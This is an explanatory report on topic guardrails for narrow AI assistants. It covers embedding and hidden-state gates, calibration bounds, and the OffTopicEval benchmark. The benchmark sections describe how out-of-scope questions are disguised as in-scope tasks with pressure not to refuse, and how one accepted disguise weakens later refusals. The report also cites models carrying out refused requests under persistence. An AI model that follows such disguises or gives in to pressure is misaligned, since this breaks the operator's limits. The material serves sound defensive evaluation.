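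Mallagundla and Patel (2026) point out in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that existing topical guardrails make one decision per prompt, turn or response. These classifiers therefore give the printer customer's thanks and the question about stocks a single label.

### Sending only uncertain messages to a larger model

Running a large model on every message is slow and expensive, and most messages are easy to judge. Chua and colleagues therefore suggest a cascade: a fast embedding-based gate judges each message first, and the cross-encoder rechecks only the uncertain cases. They don't report testing it. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, built and tested for a company's dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

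Their cascade works as follows:

1. A small classifier assigns the message to one of the system's known intents.
2. A second method measures how poorly the message's embedding fits the patterns in the training data. A poor fit means high uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the small classifier's intent.
4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B gets the three likeliest intents with a description of each, and either picks one or declares the message out of scope.

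Zaera and colleagues trained the larger model without any out-of-scope messages. They showed it each training message twice, once with the small classifier's candidates and the correct answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". This teaches the larger model to reject a list when none of the intents on it fit, so it may also reject a legitimate message if the small classifier leaves the correct intent out of its top three.

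Lowering the uncertainty threshold sends more messages to the larger model. The overall F1 scores were:

| Messages sent to the larger model | Three public datasets, average | Company's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Few (threshold 0.15) | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| More (0.10) | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| Many (0.05) | 0.761 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 |

Sending every message to the larger model gave slightly worse results than sending only some. The small classifier had learned the company's ordinary requests well, and the larger model sometimes replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. Without the extra training, the drop was larger, and F1 on the company's data fell from 0.831 when few messages were sent to 0.748 when all were.

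In a rare test on real users, Zaera and colleagues also labelled 6,492 of the company's user messages by hand with 42 intents. When the trained larger model classified every message, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope ones, but only 51% of the messages it flagged were out of scope. Without the training, it caught 40%. The task is harder than GovTech's because a message can concern the company's business and still match none of the 42 intents. Even so, the results are so far below 99% that a shop should test a gate on its own customers' messages before letting it refuse anyone.

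A cascade could help more at the shop with 5% off-topic traffic, where the gate flagged 590 of 10,000 messages, 95 of them wrongly. Suppose a larger model rechecks only the flagged messages, about 6% of the total. If it overturns 90% of the false refusals and 2% of the correct ones, about 10 false refusals and 485 correct ones remain. Precision rises from 84% to 98%, while recall falls from 99% to 97%. These rates are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both models tended to misjudge the same messages.

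Rechecking refusals can't catch an off-topic message that the first gate admitted. A cascade based on uncertainty can catch some of these messages, but only those the first gate classified with low confidence. A request worded like an ordinary customer question may fit the training data well enough that the first gate admits it with high confidence, so the larger model never checks it.

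## Gates that read the general model's hidden states

A trained classifier processes each request before the general model does. Some researchers skip this separate step and judge scope from the general model's hidden states, the numbers it computes from the request before it starts writing the reply. They leave the general model unchanged.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long, and the next layer turns that list into a new one. These lists are the model's *hidden states*. The last token's hidden state is particularly useful because it can contain information from the whole request. A hidden state resembles an embedding, but the model has one at every layer, and developers trained the model to predict the next word, not to place similar texts close together.

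The gate adds little work because the model already computes the hidden states it reads. When Li and colleagues timed their version, SCOPE, a pass through the model took 9.6 milliseconds without the gate and 9.8 with it. The company still pays for the model to read a refused request, but not to write a reply.

The operator also needs access to the hidden states, so it has to run an open model itself or rely on its provider to build the gate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers on hidden states that Google now uses in Gemini for another purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

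*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) applied the idea to scope earlier. It finds a direction in the hidden states that marks one category, such as health questions. When a prompt doesn't match, it adds a "refusal" direction to the hidden states, which makes the model refuse. The resulting allowlist also refused categories absent from its training data, such as gambling and financial advice. The method worked better when the permitted category was unlike the others. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

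### How SCOPE draws a boundary

Li and colleagues start with examples of in-scope and out-of-scope requests. At each layer in turn, they fit a logistic classifier that multiplies every number in the last token's hidden state, z(x), by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

S(x) = σ(w · z(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

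A higher score means the request looks further out of scope. At any threshold, a flat surface in the space of hidden states separates refused requests from admitted ones, so the boundary is *linear*.

They then measure the AUROC at each layer on out-of-scope examples held out from the fitting, and keep the layer with the highest value. This may not be the last layer, which is mainly used to predict the next word. They do this search once, before deploying the gate.

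### A threshold with a bound on false refusals

SCOPE sets its threshold by *split conformal calibration*, which needs only in-scope examples. Suppose the shop has 199 past messages that it knows are in scope and did not use to fit the boundary. It scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 190th as the threshold, so nine lie above it.

If a new in-scope message comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The gate refuses the message only if its score lands in one of the top ten places, so the chance of refusal is 10/200, or 5%, regardless of how good the scores are.

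Li and colleagues give a slightly looser bound that allows for rounding. For M calibration messages, a target rate ε and a threshold τ,

P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1) for an in-scope request x.

With 199 messages and a 5% target, the bound is 0.05 + 1/200, or 5.5%. With only 19 messages it would be 10%.

A 5% target may be too high for a shop where only 5% of messages are off topic, because about half of the gate's refusals could be wrong, as with GPT-4o mini. A 1% target would wrongly refuse fewer customers, but the stricter threshold would let more off-topic messages through.

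The bound is also an average over the calibration sets that the shop might have drawn, and the shop has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a 10% target and 100 calibration examples, there is a real chance that the true rate exceeds 15%, while with 1,600 examples it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. By the same formula, the shop's true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points around its 5% target, so a rate of 7% would be unlikely but plausible. The paper also offers a stricter calibration that holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets, though it catches fewer outliers.

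In SCOPE's own tests with a 5% target, the false refusal rate was between 1.1% and 4.5% on four datasets and 8.6% on a fifth, which contained banking requests. The bound holds on average, so the fifth result doesn't contradict it, but a bank with that result would have wrongly refused far more customers than it planned to.

A bigger worry is that the ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration messages and future in-scope messages are like cards from one shuffled deck. A shop that calibrates in June will get different questions during the Christmas rush, or after it starts selling furniture. Customers may also change how they write after the gate has refused them a few times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic may shift in such ways and that they tested only stored data in shuffled order. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini classifiers trained on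 short inputs did poorly on long ones, so a message containing a whole email thread may also fall outside what the calibration covered.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of calibration for two specialized medical models. Its gate switches off more and more of a model's neurons until the answer changes, on the theory that answers to in-scope questions take longer to change. The false refusal rate stayed within every target for an eye-care model but exceeded the higher targets for a mental-health model. The gate also requires the model to generate an answer repeatedly, whereas SCOPE requires it to process the request only once.

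This bound does not limit false admissions, unlike the guarantee on replies described in a later section. A gate that ignored the request and refused 5% of messages at random would satisfy the bound but admit 95% of out-of-scope requests. Something similar happened in one of SCOPE's tests, where the permitted texts were newsgroup posts and the out-of-scope test texts came from a source not used in development. One scoring method had a respectable AUROC of 0.84 but refused none of the out-of-scope texts at the calibrated threshold. The linear gate had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but refused 40%.

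SCOPE also includes a sequential test, with a running score that rises about sixfold with each refusal and falls by about a quarter with each admission. If the score reaches 100, the shop can conclude that the gate is refusing a larger share of requests than it would if every request were in scope. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

### Distant requests and near ones

How well any of these gates works depends heavily on how close the out-of-scope requests are to the permitted ones. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, distinguish between requests from a distant domain and near requests, which come from the same domain but have a different intent. If the scope is judging the sentiment of film reviews, "Who was the first American in space?" comes from a distant domain. If the scope is bank transfers, "What is in my bank accounts?"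 is a near request.

Li and colleagues compared several gates on one model, Llama 2 7B. The distant test used film reviews as the permitted texts. The near tests used customer requests from CLINC150, a collection covering 150 intents in many areas of life, and Banking77, the bank dataset that NVIDIA used to test its dialog flows. The AUROC results were:

| Gate | Uses out-of-scope training examples | Film reviews | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
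|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Single direction | Yes | 0.997 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Linear gate | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a hidden state is from the average hidden state of in-scope requests, giving more weight to differences in directions where in-scope requests vary little.

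Every gate handled the film reviews almost perfectly. On the near tests, cosine similarity did little better than a coin toss, and on Banking77 it did worse: out-of-scope requests tended to look more in scope than the permitted ones. (A different method in the same comparison has identical Banking77 figures to four decimal places, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

The linear gate had a large advantage, though, because it learned from labelled out-of-scope examples, while cosine similarity had only in-scope examples to compare with. It also used the best layer the researchers could find, while the standard methods used the last layer. The single-direction gate had both advantages but still reached only 0.70 to 0.81 on the near tests. It uses only the line from the average in-scope hidden state to the average out-of-scope one, so the linear gate's ability to weight each number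 in the hidden state separately must have helped too.

A shop can easily collect or generate out-of-scope examples such as requests for limericks. But the gate needs training on out-of-scope questions closer to the shop's business, such as those about customs duty or another shop's warranty, and these are harder to anticipate.

Cosine similarity may also be better than this comparison suggests. Liu and colleagues applied it to hidden states from the earlier LLaMA models, again without out-of-scope training examples. For one area of CLINC150 at a time, they treated half the intents as in scope and the rest as out of scope. The 7B model reached an AUROC of 0.89 on both banking and travel, and the 65B model reached 0.96 and 0.98 respectively. Their splits differ from SCOPE's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that cosine similarity alone doesn't explain the score of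 0.53.

The AUROCs were again good despite many errors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-scope requests, the 7B model let through 59% of the out-of-scope banking requests and 74% of the travel ones. The 65B model let through 20% and 8%, respectively.

The near-perfect scores on distant domains also call for some caution. SCOPE's main distant test, for example, compared film reviews with text from a German-English translation dataset. These texts differ in style as well as subject, and a gate can use either difference to tell them apart. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for a limerick writes in much the same style as one who asks about a parcel. A gate could probably still separate those requests easily, but these experiments don't quite test that.

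### Fine boundaries and reworded requests

Sometimes the supported and unsupported requests concern the same business. Li and colleagues split Banking77's 77 intents into 38 that the service supports and 39 that it doesn't. The linear gate had an AUROC of 0.45 and refused only 4% of the out-of-scope requests. Its target allowed it to refuse 5% of legitimate requests, so it did no better than refusing requests at random. Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.70, but caught only 18% of the out-of-scope requests.

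The result is hard to reconcile with the linear gate's score of 0.958 on Banking77 in the other comparison, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the out-of-scope training examples resembled the test requests more closely in one experiment than in the other. A bank planning a gate like this should expect the lower figure until its own tests show otherwise. Some methods can make these distinctions. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) reports an out-of-scope F1 of 0.88 with half of Banking77's intents in scope, using a separate embedding model.

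In another test, a language model reworded 500 Banking77 requests without changing what the customer wanted. They were still in scope, so every refusal was a false one. The results at the 5% target were:

| Scoring method | Unsupported intents refused | Reworded in-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear gate | 4% | 13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 9% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 18% | 100% |

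Mahalanobis distance refused every reworded request, although it had looked like the best choice for the fine boundary. It measures how unusual a request is, and the wording of these was unusual, perhaps because a language model doesn't write like a bank customer. The linear gate was less sensitive to the rewording because it checks whether a request resembles particular out-of-scope examples. In this test those examples came from newsgroup posts, which are nothing like banking requests.

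Even the linear gate refused 13% of the requests, more than twice its target. The requests asked for the same things as before, but they no longer came from the same distribution as the calibration messages, so the bound didn't apply. A bank could face the same problem if its customers start using an AI assistant to write their messages.

### Learning from in-scope examples alone

Shaheen and Mendelson, at the Technion in Israel, train their gate without out-of-scope examples. The gate learns how the general model usually processes permitted requests and flags requests that the model processes differently.

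The raw hidden states are hard to use for this because each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, here about 16,000, of which only a few are nonzero. Its developers train it to rebuild the hidden state from that list, so the few nonzero numbers have to contain the information needed to do so. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "terms related to business acquisitions and financial transactions".

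The gate uses ready-made autoencoders, one for each layer, and works as follows:

1. It converts the hidden states at every layer into features and averages them over the request's tokens.
2. It discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest at each layer.
3. It looks at every pair made of one feature from a layer and one from the next, and uses counts from in-scope examples to estimate how usual that pair is.
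4. It averages the results over all pairs and layers. A high average means an unfamiliar request.

For step 3, let C(i, j) be the number of in-scope examples in which feature i is active at one layer and feature j at the next, and let N(i) be the total of C(i, j) over all j. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. Each pair adds −log p(j | i) to the score.

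Suppose a feature for parcels is active in 100 of the shop's examples. Each example has ten active features at the next layer, so N(i) is 1,000. If a feature for delivery dates is active at that layer in 80 of those examples, and α is 0.01, the probability is 80.01/1,160, or about 0.07, and the pair adds 2.7 to the score. A pair that never occurred in the examples has a probability of 0.01/1,160 and adds 11.7. A request that activates many unfamiliar pairs therefore gets a high score, whatever its subject.

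When Shaheen and Mendelson tried a similar method on the strongest raw hidden-state values instead of autoencoder features, the average AUROC on news articles was 0.75 rather than 0.91. More elaborate ways of modelling the sequence of layers did no better than counting pairs.

They compared their gate with a method from *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). That method fine-tunes a copy of the general model on in-scope text, then compares how probable a request's text is under the copy and under the original. The more fine-tuning has raised the probability, the more likely the request is in scope. Like the Technion gate, the method needs no out-of-scope examples, but the company has to train and run a second large model.

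The near-domain AUROCs with Google's Gemma 2 models were:

| Test | Feature pairs, 2B model | Feature pairs, 9B model | Fine-tuned copy, 2B model | Fine-tuned copy, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, one section in scope | 0.88–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
| ROSTD, assistant requests | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS, assistant requests | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
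| CLINC150, all 150 intents in scope | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The feature pairs performed clearly best on news articles and came close to the best on ROSTD. In the SNIPS test, the permitted requests concerned music, books and films, and the gate had to refuse requests for weather forecasts and restaurant bookings. A narrow assistant has roughly this kind of boundary, and an AUROC of 0.97 without any out-of-scope examples is a good result. But the larger model did worse on that test, so a company can't assume that a better general model makes a better gate.

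The fine-tuned copy was stronger on distant domains. With newsgroup posts in scope, its AUROC was above 0.99 against every outside dataset, while the feature pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.99. The weakest result was on film reviews, where the 2B gate would have had to refuse 62% of the permitted texts to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

The gate clearly failed on CLINC150. With the 2B model, it would have had to refuse 83% of legitimate requests to catch 95% of out-of-scope ones. With the 9B model, it would have had to refuse 48%, still far too high for a shop. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the intents being finer-grained than the features. If the features can represent "money" and "account" but not the difference between two banking requests, both requests produce much the same pairs.

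The breadth of the scope probably contributed as well. SCOPE's tests each used one area of CLINC150, but here all 150 intents were in scope, from banking to mechanical instructions. Training on such varied requests covers a great many pairs, so few new requests will look unfamiliar. The dataset is difficult for other methods too. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a fine-tuned classifier caught 58.1% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, though a Claude model given only instructions caught 85.6%.

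Some of the gate's apparent errors on the news articles came from debatable labels. When only business news was in scope, the technology articles it admitted most confidently were mostly about company finances, including one on Intel's rising profits. A human editor might well have put them in the business section. Similar cases would come up in a shop, such as a question about a faulty charger that is partly about returns and partly about electrical safety.

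The features should also help a developer see why the gate admitted a request. For a story about a computer maker's quarterly loss, the listed features sensibly concerned acquisitions and financial reporting. For an article about Microsoft's messaging software, one was "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity". Shaheen and Mendelson also say they listed the pairs that raised each article's score the most, which is an odd way to explain a low score, because a developer needs to see the familiar pairs that kept it down.

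## OffTopicEval: out-of-scope requests disguised as permitted ones

Most of the tests so far used undisguised out-of-scope requests. Lei and colleagues built the OffTopicEval benchmark to find out what happens when such requests are disguised as permitted ones. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Each assistant in OffTopicEval is a general model with a system prompt and no topic gate, and the benchmark counts how often the model itself refuses. The results show which out-of-scope requests a general model answers without a gate, and these are the requests a company would want a gate to stop.

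### Twenty-one assistants and their questions

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants. Each prompt describes the assistant's job, lists what it may and may not do, warns about attempts to override its rules, and includes a refusal message and sample replies. BankHelper, for example, explains how to check a balance or activate a card, but must not transfer money or give financial advice. Other assistants help people book accommodation or prepare for medical visits.

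Every assistant receives three sets of questions, each in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. Only questions that all three considered in scope stayed in the set.
- 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions, the same for every assistant. They come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as virology, astronomy and law.
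- A disguised version of each of those 3,351 questions, written separately for each assistant. That makes 70,371 disguised questions per language.

Most of the plain questions are far from anything the assistants do, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how they handle requests close to their permitted topics, such as the shop customer's question about customs duty.

OffTopicEval disguises a question by having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite it as part of a plausible task in the assistant's own field, much as the employee in NVIDIA's apple-pie tutorial presented a recipe request as a matter of company policy. The rewritten messages also include pressure not to refuse, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of that pressure from that of the disguise.

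### Keeping the question the same

A disguised request has to ask for the same thing as the original, or a model that answers it may have done nothing wrong. Write x for the plain question, T(x) for the rewritten one, and Q for a text's *query content*, the minimum information it must keep to get the same response. The condition is

Q(T(x)) = Q(x).

If BankHelper shouldn't answer a virology question, it shouldn't answer the same question inside a story about banking either.

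Q has no formula, so Lei and colleagues approximated it by having another model, Mistral 24B, extract the core of both texts and judge whether they matched. When both texts were multiple-choice questions, they also checked that the answers were the same. The average content score was 98.55%, and about 98.97% of the rewritten questions kept their answer.

Lei and colleagues also put the plain questions and the BankHelper versions to five models. Each model gave the same answer to both versions in only 73% to 77% of the pairs, and accuracy fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. They conclude that the disguise makes models answer worse. This is plausible, since a long story can distract a model from a question that hasn't changed, but some rewritings may also have damaged the question. Such damage matters less than it seems for judging scope, because a slightly garbled virology question is still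 outside a bank assistant's scope.

### The operational-safety score

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one number. Let A be the percentage of in-scope questions that a model accepts, and R the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

OS = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

Qwen-3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope ones and 28.70% of the disguised ones. So R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and

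OS = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) ≈ 77.8.

A model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores 0. But a model that accepts every in-scope question, refuses every plain out-of-scope one, and fails to refuse any disguised one has A = 100 and R = 50, which gives 66.7. A model can therefore score around 70 while refusing almost no disguised requests, so the separate refusal rates are more informative.

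### The 2025 results

These are the English results for eleven of the models, in percent:

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
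| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Across the twelve open models in the main comparison, the average refusal rate was 70% for plain questions and 26% for disguised ones. The paper's summary says models missed 12.24% of plain questions, which matches the average for just three large models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. The summary also gives a failure rate of 70.72% for disguised questions, but that number matches the percentage-point drop in those three models' refusal rate from plain to disguised questions. The three models failed to refuse 83% of the disguised questions.

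It is fairer to compare a model's refusal rate on disguised questions with its rate on in-scope ones than with 50%, which Lei and colleagues treat as chance. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.7% of disguised questions and only 1% of in-scope ones, so it could still tell them apart to some extent. Gemma 3 27B did worse than chance, refusing 18% of disguised questions and 26% of in-scope ones.

GPT-4o mini scored 92.7%, but it also refused more than a third of the legitimate questions. Strangely, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the undisguised questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps the short exam questions resembled harmless requests, while the long stories that pressed for an answer resembled attempts at manipulation.

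Even the models with the highest scores can still fail. Lei and colleagues show Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-5 each answering an out-of-scope coding question after further rewriting, but they withhold the details of how it was rewritten. One success against each model is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Reasoning before replying had mixed effects. With reasoning, Qwen-3 8B's refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 46% to 6%, and the 14B and 32B models also got worse. But the rate rose from 24% to 93% for the 30B model and from 9% to 49% for the 4B model. For those two sizes, OffTopicEval compared separately released reasoning and non-reasoning models. The paper suggests that reasoning helps a model justify accepting a question, but these increases show that this can't be true of reasoning in general.

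More detailed system prompts usually helped. With more sections in the prompt, Mistral 24B's refusals of disguised questions rose from 7% to 77%, though its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 91% to 72%. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 4% of disguised questions with the full prompt.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval results for the leading models of 2026. The strongest 2025 models did well enough that their successors may handle these particular disguises well. Still, GPT-5 scored 36 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on disguised questions, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it will handle them.

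Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a sample of the benchmark on five open models in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. The newest, Olmo 3.1 32B, accepted 80% of in-scope questions. It refused 50% of the plain out-of-scope questions but only 14% of the disguised ones. Smaller open models, which many companies use because they are cheap, may well still have this problem.

### After one disguised request succeeds

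In a two-turn experiment, Lei and colleagues began each conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously accepted, then sent another out-of-scope question. They used only the human-resources assistant. The percentages refused, without and with the earlier success, were:

| Model | Plain, alone | Plain, after a success | Disguised, alone | Disguised, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
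| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.7 | 99.1 | 74.2 | 23.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9 | 99.3 | 92.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9 | 80.6 | 94.9 | 69.5 |

After one disguised question had succeeded, Llama answered nearly half of the plain out-of-scope questions. Gemma and Mistral kept refusing plain questions but became much more likely to answer disguised ones.

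The human-resources assistant was unusually resistant to begin with. Llama refused 69% of disguised questions in that role, against 4% across all 21 assistants, so the drops could differ for other assistants. Some of the weakening may also come from having any earlier conversation. In a separate test with BankHelper, the researchers put ordinary banking questions before an undisguised out-of-scope one. Gemma and Mistral then changed their decision in about 3% to 6% of cases and Qwen-3 30B in none, which suggests that accepting a disguised question weakens later refusals more than ordinary conversation does.

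*BLINDSPOT* (2026) shows that persistence still works on some recent models. It measures how often an AI agent that refuses a safety-critical request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. This is only indirect evidence about off-topic requests, because the requests tested were dangerous rather than off topic and the lapses followed a refusal rather than an acceptance.

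A separate gate that classifies each message by itself, as GovTech's classifier does, would not weaken in this way, because its input doesn't include the earlier request that got through. NVIDIA's topic-control model might weaken, because its input is the whole conversation. That context helps it interpret a follow-up like "And for children?", but also includes the out-of-scope answer the assistant should not have given.

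### How disguise might affect each gate

Nobody seems to have published a test of a separate topic gate on disguised requests like these with their content intact, so conclusions about the gates in the earlier sections are mostly inference.

Similarity allowlists are the most obviously vulnerable to disguised requests. Lei and colleagues plotted embeddings of questions for MediScheduler, a medical scheduling assistant, and found that disguised questions lay closer to the in-scope cluster than plain ones did. They call the shift "moderate rather than drastic", and the groups did not fully overlap. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. This distorts distances, so the plot can't show cosine similarities or how often a gate would wrongly admit disguised questions.

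A moderate shift could be enough, though. In the shop's invented embeddings, "Where is my parcel?" is at (3, 4), and the request for a sorting function is at (4, −3), at right angles to it. If a disguise turned the request halfway towards the parcel question, the angle between them would be 45 degrees and their similarity 0.71, which would pass a gate with a threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 0.75. In the glossary experiment by Rzepka and colleagues, a few stray terms defeated several embedding gates, which suggests that real disguises often shift requests far enough.

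In NeMo's dialog flows, a language model labels each message, and it may label a disguised request by its cover story instead of by what it asks for. That mistake does little harm if the next step is to send a fixed reply or look up an order, but it does more if the general model writes the reply.

A cover story can help a request about a forbidden subject get past a blocklist. A check on the reply may still catch the answer, but if the reply to a disguised multiple-choice question is a single letter, the reply alone doesn't reveal the subject.

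Trained classifiers can compare the whole message with the scope, so they might detect that a banking story ends in a question about viruses. Their success rate probably depends on whether their training data included such stories. GovTech's examples included attempts to get around the scope, while NVIDIA's distractors mostly changed the subject openly.

If a gate reads hidden states, a disguised request's permitted subject should make it look more in scope, but its odd, elaborate wording may make it look less so. In the test by Li and colleagues, the distance-based gate refused every reworded banking request, so it might also stop many disguised requests. But it would be reacting to their wording, and no bank would accept a gate that refused so many legitimate requests. The linear gate in the same test reacted less to wording, so the permitted subject would probably affect it more.

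The closest thing to a direct test comes from Uber. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a gate in which a language model compares each message with written descriptions of permitted or forbidden requests. Their benchmark has four assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Many of its out-of-scope messages are requests that would suit one of the other three, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. The results were:

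| What the gate received | Out-of-scope messages caught | In-scope messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, refined after studying errors | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The gap between the lists is expected for requests that nobody thought to forbid. These requests are fluent and businesslike, which makes them harder than exam questions, but they aren't disguised. A hotel booking request, for example, isn't worded as a banking question. The benchmark's labels also follow the same allowlist that the gate enforces, whereas real traffic seldom fits an allowlist so neatly. Pal and colleagues also considered embedding gates and rated their classification performance as low, partly because the gates handled unfamiliar requests poorly.

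Uber's gate runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OffTopicEval, a version of that model working as an assistant refused only 24% of disguised out-of-scope questions. It may do better as a gate, where it only has to classify each question, but that would need testing.

Even an imperfect gate should help. Suppose it stops half of all disguised requests, and the general model refuses 28.7% of the rest, as Qwen-3 235B did. Then 0.5 × 0.713, or about 36%, get an answer, compared with 71% without the gate. The true figure would probably be higher, because requests disguised well enough to pass the gate are also likely to get past the model.

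### Restating the request before answering

Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the end of the user's message. One tells the model to write the closest minimal version of the question before deciding whether to answer, which should strip away the cover story. The other tells it to disregard the preceding text and return to its system prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of in-scope questions accepted, followed by the percentage of disguised questions refused:

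| Model | No addition | Restate the request | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 / 27.8 | 90.8 / 75.1 | 84.4 / 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 4.2 | 91.4 / 37.1 | 98.3 / 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 / 24.0 | 88.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 96.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 / 76.4 | 76.3 / 89.4 | 79.7 / 99.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 / 18.2 | 92.7 / 19.5 | 37.1 / 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 / 63.4 | 98.4 / 74.5 | 98.2 / 73.4 |
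| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 / 37.3 | 81.9 / 70.6 | 56.6 / 93.8 |

Restating the request helped every model except Gemma, which barely improved on disguised questions and whose refusal rate on plain out-of-scope questions fell from 94% to 64%. Returning to the system prompt produced larger gains on most models, but Gemma and Flash-Lite then refused roughly half or more of in-scope questions. The effect also varied with language. The same instruction cut Mistral's acceptance of in-scope questions from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

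Even small increases in false refusals matter to a shop. If it receives 10,000 messages, 500 of them off topic, then at Phi-4's rates restating raises the number of legitimate customers refused from about 462 to 878. Even if all 500 off-topic messages were disguised, restating would catch only 237 more of them, so the shop would refuse almost two more legitimate customers for each extra catch. The tradeoff is much better for Llama with the reminder about its system prompt, which adds about 126 false refusals and catches up to 406 more off-topic messages.

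Restating may account for only part of the gain. Both additions also require the model to state whether it will answer before it does so, which may help too, and Lei and colleagues report no test of that requirement alone. The stated decision also gives ordinary software something to act on, much as a gate does, although the same model still judges the request and answers it in one pass.

Dong and colleagues strengthen the system prompt without adding any text. Before producing each token, a model gives every candidate a score. Their method computes the scores twice, once with the company's system prompt and once with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerates the difference:

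adjusted score = z_company + α × (z_company − z_generic).

Suppose a token that begins a refusal scores 2 under the shop's prompt and 0 under the generic one, while a token that begins an answer scores 3 under the shop's prompt and 4 under the generic one. Ordinarily the model answers, because 3 is higher than 2. With α = 1, the refusal token's score becomes 2 + (2 − 0) = 4 and the answer token's becomes 3 + (3 − 4) = 2, so the model refuses.

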